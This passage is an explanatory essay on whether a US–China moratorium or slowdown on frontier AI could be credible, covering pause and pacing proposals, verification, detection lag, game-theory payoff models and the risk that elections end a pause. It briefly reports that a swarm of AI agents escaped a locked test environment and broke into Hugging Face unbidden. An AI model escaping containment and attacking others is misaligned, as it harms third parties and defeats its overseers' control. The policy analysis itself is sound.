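# Whether an AI moratorium between the United States and its rivals can be credible

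## What a moratorium is and when a promise to keep one is credible

An AI moratorium, or pause, is an agreed halt to a defined kind of AI development, for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. Most proposals cover only frontier systems, the most capable models at a given time, and would not restrict everyday uses of AI. American and Chinese companies build most of those systems, so a moratorium that excluded either country would achieve little. In 2026 the AI industry and the American government began to argue openly about the idea, which campaigners had earlier promoted through petitions.

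On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published a short letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), reprinted it and counted 1,224 signatories. They wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody has the tools to slow the whole field. They asked the US government to back an international effort to build those tools. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request.

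Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of the signatories, went further on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI systems had begun to do a growing share of the work of building their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that nobody had told them to attack. He thinks an extra year or two spent making AI systems behave as intended could greatly reduce the danger. His plan begins with placing outside evaluators in each frontier company, then sets common limits among companies in democratic countries, and ends with an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

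By then Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, had already ruled out a pause. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said on September 8, as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). He spoke four days before Amodei published, so he was not answering him, and the letter's signatories had not asked for a pause either. But a China that would not keep to a pause would presumably not keep to a slower pace, so anyone who wants any joint slowdown has to answer his objection.

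### What would stop

A full halt would end the training of new frontier models. The closest proposal with wide support is a 2025 petition from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The Center for AI Safety, a research organization, reported more than 50,000 signatories. They want to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports building it. This ban would still allow some frontier work, and somebody would have to decide what counts as superintelligence.

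A cap on training runs limits the compute, or processing power, that a developer may use to train a model. Compute is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Developers also improve a model after its main training run, in what they call post-training, and a cap on the main run doesn't limit this. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes limits on post-training too, under which inspectors would measure how much a model had improved and check which skills the training data targeted.

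The same two researchers prioritize restricting automated AI research, in which AI systems design better AI systems with little human help. Under their rules, inspectors would check whether the largest computing jobs were for such research. The rules could also limit how long AI agents work on their own and bar AI systems from starting training runs. Human researchers could still improve models, but more slowly.

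A conditional pause begins when an agreed warning sign appears. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal for AI developers, ties the pause to tests for dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent thought that companies should pause if tests found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes a similar arrangement between states, in which Washington and Beijing would define a "genuine security threat" from AI and later use that definition as the trigger for a slowdown. It takes the phrase from a post by Chinese state television.

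Amodei wants pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier development without stopping it. He wrote in September that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, a step towards restricting automated research. His company, Anthropic, had sounded less categorical in June. According to Fudan University, it then advocated a mechanism for the leading laboratories to slow down or pause frontier training.

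The people who signed the July letter agreed only on wanting the means to slow down later, if necessary. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world may urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. A colleague who goes by viemccoy is "not in favor of stopping". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, does not know whether a slowdown will ever be needed but thinks it is negligent to have no plan for one.

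These differences affect how far anyone could trust the promise. A government that trains a model above an agreed FLOP ceiling has clearly broken its word. A pacing agreement, such as a promise to take "adequate time" over safety, is easier to sign, but unless it includes numbers or tests it is also easier to evade, because a government can dispute what it promised.

### Not knowing, and not being able to promise

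A credible commitment is a promise that others expect its maker to keep. Both governments may sincerely want a moratorium when they sign it, but its credibility depends on how a leader will later weigh the consequences of breaking it.

A deal can fail because the parties lack information. Suppose Chinese leaders fear losing control of AI as much as anyone in Washington does, and would keep to a pause. If American officials cannot tell, they will refuse an agreement that would have held. Evidence can fix this problem. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, quoted by the Center for American Progress, argues that one strong way to influence China is to show honestly what American researchers are observing and what they are doing about it. The Center for American Progress suggests giving Chinese officials a technical briefing on the Hugging Face break-in.

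A commitment problem is harder, because it can remain even when all sides have full information. It arises when a deal would benefit all sides but fails because one side would later gain by breaking it. Both governments may be sincere, and each may know that the other is. But three years later, one of them might be within reach of a decisive lead, or its engineers might report that they have solved the safety problem that led to the pause. That government would then gain by breaking the deal. The other government can foresee this during negotiations, and it may refuse to sign for that reason alone.

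"The Chinese won't pause" could describe either problem, or it could simply be a forecast that Beijing would reject the offer. The Center for American Progress noticed this ambiguity and considered both that Chinese cooperation could change Bessent's calculation and that nothing would. Mowshowitz raises a similar question about Amodei, whose objection to a pause seems to assume that America stops while China continues. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if it included all relevant parties. If he would, the only problem left would be getting everyone to join and stay in. But Amodei also believes that companies can build AI safely and that its benefits are great, and those reasons not to pause would remain even if every rival kept its word.

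The Center for American Progress argues that serious talks on pacing need mutual self-interest but not mutual trust. That seems right for starting talks, but self-interest is not enough to keep a moratorium in place, because it can change after the signing. The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race* (2026) reports that Bessent told the same September 8 audience that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter". A Chinese official who reads that has some reason to wonder whether the United States would keep a promise to hold back once victory looked close.

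### Secret cheating and open exit

A party can break a moratorium in two ways. Secret cheating is breaking the agreement while appearing to comply, for example by training a model in an undeclared data center. Open exit is leaving the agreement publicly, whether lawfully or not.

The usual answer to cheating is verification, which means checking that the other party is complying. Its value depends on how likely it is to catch a violation and on the detection lag, the time between the start of a violation and its discovery. If a party discovers a forbidden training run a year after it starts, the model may already be finished.

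Even perfect inspection would not keep the United States in a moratorium. Suppose inspectors could see every chip and every training run in both countries, without error or delay. In the third year, a new American president could still announce that the United States is leaving and send the Chinese inspectors home. American companies would still have their chips and could resume training that week. Inspection would at least have assured Beijing that nobody started early, which is useful.

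Some simple arithmetic makes the same point. Let *K* be what a government gains by keeping the deal, *S* what it gains by cheating in secret, *p* the chance that others catch it and *L* what it loses if they do. Cheating does not pay as long as

*K* > *S* − *pL*.

Take invented values of 10 for *K*, 16 for *S* and 10 for *L*. Inspectors then have to catch more than 60 percent of violations. For open exit, let *X* be the gain from leaving and *D* the price of leaving. The government stays as long as

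*K* > *X* − *D*.

The second condition does not include *p*, because a government that announces its departure has nothing to hide. If *X* is also 16 and the penalty for leaving is only 3, the government gets 13 by leaving and 10 by staying, so it leaves. Better inspectors would not change that decision, but a larger penalty might, as might anything that made leaving less useful or staying more useful.

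These values can change. A type shift is a change in a state's aims after it has made a promise, which can happen when new leaders take over or existing leaders change their minds. It can lower *K* or raise *X* even if the agreement stays the same. If the state leaves the agreement, the other parties' options depend on breakout time, which is how long the departing state needs to reach the capability that the agreement ruled out. The other parties could bargain, punish or catch up if they had two years, but could do very little in a few weeks.

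Choussat and Khoja's case for a slowdown concentrates on cheating, which they argue human inspectors inside the companies could catch with existing methods. They say much less about a country leaving the agreement, noting that if either country "later revoked that access", the other could still slow it down through export controls, sabotage of key suppliers or cyberattacks. Those measures would penalize leaving or lengthen breakout time, and they need to be defended separately from the use of inspectors.

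### Who would have to keep the promise

The American and Chinese governments matter most because their countries have most of the world's AI computing power. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion piece that gives no source for its figures, puts the United States at roughly 75 percent of global capacity, China at 15 percent and the European Union at about 5 percent. If these figures are roughly right, open withdrawal from a moratorium should worry Beijing more than Washington. Whichever country left, the other could restart the same day, but the United States would have five times as much computing power as China. Washington would worry more about a violation it could not detect. Anthropic cautions against reading too much into compute, since it considers Chinese laboratories "not far behind" in the quality of their models despite the democracies' large advantage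 in chips.

Neither Washington nor Beijing has welcomed a slowdown. Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026) reports that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. Amodei's own terms lend that suspicion some support. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026) notes that he insists a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, and that he supports restrictions on advanced chips for China. The two governments have nonetheless agreed to hold a dialogue on AI.

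Companies build AI, so a state that promises a moratorium is promising to restrain firms that may not want restraint. These include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the American labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the others do, but all are worse off if everyone defects. The labs also can't simply agree among themselves to slow down. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed the July letter, mentioned antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, and Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination will need government support. The US government can stop a company when it chooses to. According to the Center for American Progress, it used export controls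 in 2026 to take two of Anthropic's models off the market for weeks.

The Korea Times' three shares leave about 5 percent of the world's AI computing for Russia and every other country combined, so on those figures Russia could not soon build a frontier system from its own resources. It could still host someone else's chips or obtain a stolen model. So could any other state outside an agreement, and a country that wanted to cheat might find it convenient to do so there. Ball thinks that the United States and China are enough to begin with and that their example would lead many others to join. That may be true of countries that depend on one of them for chips, but a state that already has chips and a buyer for the computing time would have less reason to follow.

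## Why each side fears that the other will cheat

A moratorium could start with two members, the United States and China. For as long as it lasted, each would have to judge how tempted the other was to break it. Game theory has two simple models of this situation, and cooperation is harder to sustain in one than in the other.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In the assurance game, also called the stag hunt, each side prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. The name "stag hunt" comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag together. A hunter who doubts his partner will instead go after a hare, which he can catch alone.

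The table gives invented values for what one government receives in each case.

| Outcome for one government | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3 | 3 |
| It races while its rival pauses | 6 | 2 |
| It pauses while its rival races | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the government gets a payoff of 6 instead of 3 by racing against a rival that has paused, and 1 instead of 0 by racing against a rival that races, so it always races. In the assurance game, it prefers a joint pause to a lead but still doesn't want to pause alone, so its choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. With these payoffs, it pauses if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to pause.

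### How dangerous it is to win

The two columns differ only in the value of winning alone, which depends on how dangerous each side thinks winning would be. Suppose a lone lead is worth 6 to a government that keeps control of its AI, and losing control lowers that value by 40. If the chance of losing control is 10 percent, the lead is worth 6 − 4 = 2, less than the 3 from a joint pause, so the government would rather pause with its rival. At 5 percent the lead is worth 4, so the government would rather cheat. Its preference switches at 7.5 percent. Nobody can measure this risk to within a few percentage points, so two governments could look at the same evidence and one could prefer a joint pause while the other prefers to cheat.

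The prisoner's dilemma fits if leaders expect to control what they build. AI brings commercial and military gains well before it is powerful enough to threaten its owner, so a government that keeps developing it gains something even if it never reaches superintelligence. Bessent and Trump, in their remarks about winning the AI race, put a very high value on the prize. Cheating may also be safer than open racing. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), an essay collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Miles Brundage argues that fierce rivalry makes companies and countries cut corners on safety. A government that trained a model in secret while its rival stood still would feel less of that pressure and could take its time, which would make winning less dangerous and cheating more attractive.

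The best argument for the assurance game is that an out-of-control AI system would also harm the country that built it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July belonged to an American company, and there are no reports that a rival had tampered with them. The danger may also be greatest when winning is most valuable. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found in a formal model that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the odds of victory.

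Some American officials talk as if they were in an assurance game. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reports that when an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would consider a pause if the risks became intolerable, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. In a prisoner's dilemma, China's choice would not matter, since the United States would do better by racing either way. Bessent's claim that America can't pause because the Chinese won't also makes the American decision depend on China's. These statements are weak evidence, though, because a politician who had no intention of pausing might say the same thing to put the blame on the rival.

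If AI is an assurance game, the problem should be fairly easy to solve. In his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon considered it far-fetched that two states would miss the better outcome if coordination were the only obstacle, because they could talk to each other. But talking works less well if each side suspects that the other secretly prefers to cheat, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

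Negotiators have good reason to plan for the prisoner's dilemma, because terms strong enough to hold there would also hold in the assurance game, whereas weaker terms might hold only in the latter. The game could also change during the pause. If researchers used the time to make AI safer, the chance of losing control might fall from 10 percent to 5, and both governments would have more reason to cheat than when they signed.

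### How long a breach can stay hidden

Players who meet only once in a prisoner's dilemma have no reason to cooperate. If players expect to keep meeting, each can threaten to stop cooperating after a betrayal, and the threat may be enough to keep both cooperating. The threat works less well when a betrayal can stay hidden for a long time.

The following model is the author's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose both sides race permanently once either discovers a breach. In each period a side receives *a* if both pause, *b* if both race and *g* if it cheats undetected, where *g* > *a* > *b*. The discount factor *d*, between 0 and 1, is the value today of one unit of payoff received a period from now. *L* is now the detection lag in periods.

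A side that keeps its word forever receives *a* in every period, which is worth *a* / (1 − *d*) today. A side that cheats receives *g* for *L* periods and *b* from then on. Multiplying both totals by (1 − *d*) gives a simple comparison. Honesty pays at least as well as cheating if

*a* ≥ *g*(1 − *d^L*) + *b* *d^L*,

and this rearranges to

*d^L* ≥ (*g* − *a*) / (*g* − *b*).

A country has more reason to cheat when the gain from cheating is larger or the lag before punishment is longer, because a later punishment counts for less.

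If *a* = 3, *b* = 1, *g* = 6 and the discount factor is 0.95 a quarter, the right-hand side is 3/5, or 0.6. The value of *d^L* is 0.63 for a lag of nine quarters and just under 0.6 for ten, so the pause holds if the lag is at most nine quarters, a little over two years. If the gain from cheating rises to *g* = 11, the right-hand side becomes 8/10, and the lag can be at most four quarters.

The limit also depends on how long the parties expect the agreement to last, because a government that doubts the future of a deal has less to lose by cheating on it. If there is a 5 percent chance each quarter that the pause will collapse for some other reason, such as a change of government, the effective discount factor falls to about 0.90. With *g* back at 6, the limit then falls from nine quarters to four.

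This calculation assumes that the cheat loses its entire lead once it is discovered. If it instead keeps some of the lead and receives 2 in each period after discovery, rather than 1, the longest tolerable lag drops from nine quarters to five. If it keeps enough to receive 3 or more, the condition fails however short the lag is, because the cheat does at least as well after being punished as it would have done by complying.

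Fearon illustrates the extreme case with two gunslingers. Each would most like to kill the other by stealth, but prefers living in peace to an open gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot the other in the back. Expecting to meet again doesn't deter them, because a dead man cannot retaliate. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse similarly argue that a breach of an AI agreement could do so much harm that later penalties would be useless. They prefer chips that block forbidden training to inspectors who discover it afterwards.

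### Why fast shifts in power defeat bargains

Fearon asked why states fight when war destroys things they could have divided between them. Part of his answer is secrecy. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders expected to beat Japan easily, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan could not correct the Russians without endangering its plans, and the Russians would have had no reason to believe it anyway. The other part is the commitment problem, which can arise even between states whose aims never change, because no authority enforces their bargains.

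Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that large, rapid shifts in power link several forms of this problem. To avoid war, a state that is weak but growing must promise its stronger rival at least as much as the rival could get by fighting now. Powell concludes that if the shift is large and fast enough, the growing state is certain to want to take the promise back once it is stronger. The rival foresees this, so it fights while it still has the advantage.

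In another invented example, two states divide something worth 100 this year and 100 next year. The stronger state has an 80 percent chance of winning a war today and taking everything, but fighting would destroy a fifth of the value. War today is therefore worth 0.8 × 160 = 128 to it. By next year its chance of winning will have fallen to 20 percent, so threatening war then will get it at most 0.2 × 80 = 16. Its rival can hand over at most 100 this year, so the stronger state can get at most 116 from peace. It attacks because that is less than 128.

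Both states would have preferred a peaceful split in which the rival gave up 100 this year and 30 next year. But next year the rival will be strong enough to keep all but 16, and both know it. If the stronger state's chance of winning fell only to 60 percent, it could count on 48 next year, and there would be no war.

This logic can threaten a moratorium even if no one starts a war. If a pause gave China time to narrow the American lead in computing power, Washington would later face a stronger negotiator, and Beijing cannot credibly promise now that it won't use that strength to demand more. Powell found the same mechanism in bargaining over things that affect future power, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia in 1938. Limits on chips and training runs also affect future power, because whatever one side concedes today may weaken its position in the next round of talks.

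Better information does not always save such a bargain. In Powell's account of the 1930s, Britain first hoped that limited concessions would satisfy Hitler. As it learned more about him, it became more confident that he wanted more than it was willing to concede. Inspectors in a moratorium could likewise discover that the other side was more ambitious than expected.

Fearon was more cautious about the advantage of moving first. He showed that if the advantage of striking first is larger than both sides' combined losses from war, no peaceful division can hold without outside enforcement. But he found no evidence that leaders reasoned this way even in July 1914, when they held extreme views about the value of attacking first. He thought such advantages were more likely to reduce the number of workable bargains than to eliminate them all. If AI is similar, a large reward for cheating would leave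 fewer terms on which a pause could hold, but would not make every pause impossible.

### Whether AI would shift power that far

The argument that AI could cause a shift of this size depends on compounding. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, describe how a small lead might grow into a much larger one. At the extreme, the leader would have a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to get its way across all forms of power indefinitely. They doubt that this is possible, since the leader would also have to make itself safe from unacceptable retaliation, but they think fear of it could lead a rival to take extreme preventive action. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and argues that there is a significant risk of war before any state develops it, mainly because of commitment problems.

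Patell and Guest add that ordinary reassurances lose value when power shifts. How the United States behaves today may be a poor guide to how it would behave if other countries could no longer restrain it. A financial penalty that seems enormous now might be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer.

Fearon himself doubts that AI would produce a decisive advantage. Writing thirty years after his article on war, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that even superintelligence would probably not free a country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. To escape that threat, the country would need either a first strike that destroyed all of its rival's weapons or a nearly perfect defense. For a first strike, it would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombs at the same time, and nobody could test the plan in advance. A rival that feared a better missile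 shield could smuggle bombs past it. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with those of its adversaries, yet its nuclear forces make it very hard to invade.

If Fearon is right, the victim of a hidden AI project would be in a better position than the gunslinger, because it could still retaliate. That should make a government less afraid of signing, but some reasons to cheat would remain. He accepts that an early lead in AI could help a state take marginal territory, and that better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A lead could also bring economic gains that the rival could not reverse by threatening nuclear war.

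Leaders may not share his confidence. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, argues that what they believe about advanced AI matters more for stability than how close anyone is to building it. He does not expect AI that outperforms people across a broad range of important tasks before the 2030s, and he thinks armies and economies would need more than a few years to absorb it. But a government that wrongly believed its rival was about to win might still break a pause, or attack. Uncertainty can also help, because, as Patell and Guest point out, a rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is close to one, or that it would use one to destroy other states. A promise of restraint then only has to reduce the rival's fear enough to prevent a drastic response.

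Measurements from 2026 suggest how large a lead one side might gain from a year of undetected cheating. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) estimates that this has doubled every 89 days since 2024. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) estimates a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version that requires success 80 percent of the time. If a cheat kept up the slower rate for a year while its rival stood still, its models could handle tasks about 7 times as long as its rival's could. At the faster rate, they could handle tasks about 17 times as long.

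These figures probably overstate what a cheat could achieve. Those rates come from a whole industry working in the open, and a secret project would have fewer chips and people. METR also warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. And as Fearon notes, a country still needs factories and trained troops to turn a good idea into military power. Even so, the detection-lag formula has a weakness, because it treats the gain from cheating as constant. At the slower rate, a lag of nine quarters would let the cheat's models handle tasks more than 80 times as long as before. If the gain grew with the lead, the longest safe lag would be shorter than the formula gives.

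### Sharing discoveries in return for restraint

The usual answers to these fears are to catch cheats sooner or punish them harder. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper by Stafford and Trager (2022) for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explores another approach, in which the leading country shares some of its discoveries and the trailing country agrees in return to stop trying to overtake it. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they are not building nuclear weapons.

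In the model, two states build up knowledge of AI. In each period a state can pay for research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both states. At some unknown level of knowledge, one of them reaches "transformative AI", which benefits the winner and harms the loser in every later period. Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one with the laggard, so the gap in their knowledge stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, the bargain ends permanently.

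Paying the laggard not to race can fail where sharing knowledge with it works. The leader would keep pulling ahead until the laggard could no longer threaten to race, and would then have no reason to go on paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough that it can still threaten to race. Stafford and Trager also find cases in which only payments work.

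Whether the deal holds depends heavily on how far the leader is ahead. If ordinary AI advances are worth little, a large gap can prevent a race, because a laggard that is far enough behind gives up or accepts the deal. If they are worth more, the deal may require a gap that is neither too small nor too large. In one numerical example, it holds only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. With a gap of one, the laggard prefers to race, and with three or more, the leader is too confident of winning to share anything.

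This middle range exists only if discoveries come quickly and each has a small chance of leading to transformative AI. Ordinary advances must also be moderately valuable, because if they are worth too much, no gap will prevent a race. Surprisingly, the stakes of reaching transformative AI first must be high too, because a leader with more to lose is willing to share even when its rival is further behind.

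The bargain can survive even if one side's compliance cannot be verified. In one version of the model, the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research. The laggard may still have no reason to cheat if transformative AI is many steps away, or if accidents are likely or harmful, since research costs money and an accident would expose the cheating. In another version, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader hands one over on a fixed schedule. This deal can collapse even when nobody cheats, because a leader that has had a run of bad luck may have nothing new to share, and the laggard cannot tell this from cheating. Neither version covers the case where both sides' work is hidden, and Stafford and Trager expect that real agreements will often need some way to detect large-scale cheating.

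One historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which promised civilian nuclear technology to states that gave up the bomb. About 40 countries have the capability to build nuclear weapons, and nine have done so. It is hard to tell how much the treaty contributed to this restraint, because alliances also protected many countries that might otherwise have wanted a bomb, and some studies have found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue one.

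The model's knowledge sharing would be useful in a mutual pause. A threat to resume racing deters cheating only if the side that was cheated could still catch up, and sharing knowledge would help keep it close enough to do so. But in the model the leader keeps working and reaches transformative AI first, so the model does not describe a moratorium. If China is the laggard, Beijing would have to accept an American victory in exchange for older technology, and Washington would have to supply that technology while restricting China's access to advanced chips.

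The model's conditions also seem unlikely to hold in 2026. If Chinese laboratories are as close behind as Anthropic believes, the gap may be too small for China to give up the race. The deal also works best when transformative AI is a long way off, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's view that recursive self-improvement has begun.

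## How a change of government undermines a promise made in good faith

Governments lose elections, replace their officials and change their policies, so a Chinese official who trusted the American president would still have to consider whether that president's successor would keep the promise. The simplest models of an AI race leave this problem out because they treat each country as one player whose aims never change.

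### How much doubt a promise can survive

Patell and Guest formalize this worry using signaling theory, in which a state's "type" is a set of characteristics that other states cannot observe. The relevant one here is how much the United States would want to use a decisive strategic advantage against its rivals. Most models fix a state's type at the start, but Patell and Guest let it change. They add that a rival may expect American aims to become more aggressive as the United States gets closer to dominance.

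Their model has three steps. The United States first signals restraint, for example with a public promise that would be costly to break. The rival then decides whether to attack or wait. Finally the United States gains its advantage and either exploits it or holds back. Attacking costs the rival *c*. Waiting costs it nothing if the United States holds back and *V* if it does not. Suppose the rival is convinced that the United States is restrained today but sees a chance *p* that it will turn aggressive before the last step. The expected loss from waiting is *pV*, so the rival waits only if

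*p* ≤ *c* / *V*.

If *c* is 10 and *V* is 100, the rival can tolerate a 10 percent chance of a change of government. At 15 percent, the expected loss from waiting is 15, which is more than *c*, so the rival attacks even though it believes the other country is sincere. If *V* is 1,000, even a 2 percent chance is too much, because the expected loss is 20.

The rival's doubts about the present government count against the same allowance. If the rival sees a 5 percent chance that the United States is already aggressive, and a 5 percent chance that a restrained United States will become aggressive, the total risk is 5 + 0.95 × 5 = 9.75 percent, which leaves almost no room for other risks.

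A weak point of the formula is its assumption that an aggressive government will always exploit its advantage. In Patell and Guest's own model of public promises, even an aggressive state holds back if the penalty for breaking its word would outweigh the gain. It is therefore better to read *p* as the chance that some future government will want the advantage more than it fears the penalty, so a president who merely dislikes the deal does not count. A heavy penalty could lower *p* without changing who wins elections, although Patell and Guest doubt that ordinary political penalties would be heavy enough.

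Their model concerns restraint in using an advantage, whereas a moratorium is a promise not to build one, so the formula has to be adapted to a pause. For China, *c* becomes what it gives up by racing now, and *V* becomes how much worse off it is than under a lasting pause if it holds back and the United States then leaves. Suppose that a lasting pause is worth 3 to China, an open race is worth 1 and being left behind is worth −17. Then *c* is 2, *V* is 20 and the limit is again 10 percent. If being left behind is worth 0 instead, *V* is only 3 and China can tolerate a 67 percent chance that the United States will leave.

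Breakout time, or how long American companies would need to build the forbidden system after a U.S. exit, largely determines which of these cases is closer to the truth. The shorter it is, the more China would lose. An American president who wonders who will succeed Xi Jinping faces the same calculation about China.

### What elections do to the arithmetic

The prospect of open exit also makes secret cheating more attractive, because the future benefits of the pause count for less. Let *q* be the chance in each period that the partner quits, after which both sides race. In the detection-lag condition, the discount factor *d* becomes *d*(1 − *q*), and honesty pays if

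[*d*(1 − *q*)]^*L* ≥ (*g* − *a*) / (*g* − *b*).

Here *L* is still the detection lag, and *a*, *b* and *g* are the payoffs from a joint pause, a race and undetected cheating. With *a* = 3, *b* = 1 and *g* = 6, as before, a *q* of 0.05 per quarter cuts the longest tolerable lag from nine quarters to four.

A 5 percent risk each quarter compounds to 56 percent over a four-year presidential term. A 30 percent risk per term is about 2.2 percent a quarter, and at that rate the tolerable inspection lag is six quarters. Inspectors quick enough for an agreement between two permanent governments could be too slow for one that includes the United States.

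The formula also leaves out the extra harm an exit does to an honest partner, which, unlike a government with a hidden AI project, would be unprepared for it. If the surprise adds 10 to the honest side's loss, the tolerable lag falls from four quarters to three. Fear that an American election would lead to an exit could therefore push Beijing to start a secret project as insurance, and if inspectors found it, the next president would have a strong reason to leave.

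Moderate risks add up over several elections. If each of three elections brings a 30 percent chance that the winner will abandon the pause, the chance that it survives all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent. The risk at each election could be no more than about 21 percent for the pause to have an even chance of surviving all three, and no more than about 3.5 percent for it to have a 90 percent chance.

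This calculation assumes that the elections are identical and independent, but they would not be. A new president who kept the pause would give it the support of a second administration, and perhaps of a second party. If the risk of an election ending the pause started at 30 percent and halved after each one it survived, the pause's overall chance of survival would be 55 percent. But the risk could also rise, since several quiet years might convince voters that the danger of AI had been exaggerated.

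A short pause might avoid the problem. The Constitution bars Donald Trump from being elected again, so a new president is due in January 2029. A two-year pause that began in January 2027 would end before then, and two years is the upper end of the extra time that Amodei wants for safety work. If the same pause were signed in the summer of 2028, a new president would take office within months. The electoral calendar may matter as much as the length of the pause, but it gets little attention in most proposals for a moratorium.

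### Whether democracies keep their promises

Ideally, an estimate based on historical data would replace the invented 30 percent. No one has tried an AI moratorium, so the closest evidence comes from alliances and trade.

*Democratic states and commitment in international relations* (Gaubatz, 1996) argued that the values and institutions of liberal democracies should help them keep their commitments, contrary to an old argument that fickle voters make democracies poor partners. It found that military alliances between democracies had lasted longer than other alliances. Alliances between a democracy and a nondemocracy did not share this advantage, so the finding is only mildly encouraging for a deal with China.

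In *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009) tested the effect of new leaders more directly, using bilateral alliances between 1919 and 2001. They counted only changes in which the new leader drew support from different groups in society, as when a party backed by unions replaces one backed by business. After such a change, nondemocracies were more likely to end an alliance before its scheduled date, while the probability did not change for democracies.

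On this evidence, Washington should worry more about a new leader in Beijing than Beijing should worry about a new president. Rosendorff and Smith (2015) found a similar pattern in World Trade Organization disputes. A change of leader greatly increased the risk of a dispute in autocracies but did not increase it in democracies, and may even have reduced it. The two results are not fully independent, because Rosendorff and Smith used data shared by Leeds and Mattes. Filing a trade dispute also differs from leaving an agreement because it works within the rules, and democracies file more disputes overall.

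*Punishing the Prince*, a 2008 book by the political scientists Fiona McGillivray and Alastair Smith, proposes one reason democracies might be steadier even though their leaders change more often. In their theory, other states punish the leader who broke a promise rather than the country, by refusing to cooperate while that leader is in office and starting again with the successor. Voters who want the benefits of cooperation therefore have a reason to remove a leader who cheats, and a leader who expects this has a reason not to cheat. An autocrat is harder to remove, so the threat is weaker.

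If a president broke the moratorium, China could offer to restore it with the next one, which would make elections part of the remedy. But the new president would inherit any model trained during the breach, whereas a trade war can end when the president who started it leaves office. A fresh start would also give the new president little reason to feel bound by a predecessor's promise.

Voters would also have to care that the promise was broken. In *The art of uncommitment*, Levin and Kobayashi (2022) concluded from experiments that leaving an alliance in peacetime would often hurt an American leader politically, and they suggest this may be one reason some American alliances have lasted. But an alliance is a promise to friends, and Patell and Guest think it unclear whether Americans would want to punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country seemed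 to benefit.

Alliances may also be a misleading comparison. An ally that leaves in peacetime usually gives up protection and gains some freedom of action, while a country that leaves a moratorium could gain a lead in the most important technology of the period. In addition, democracies may have good records of keeping alliance commitments partly because they avoid promises they expect to find hard to keep. A strict AI pause would be such a promise, so the United States might keep it less reliably than it has kept its alliances.

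### What polarization changes

The data of Leeds and colleagues end in 2001. The more pessimistic research concerns what has happened to American politics since then.

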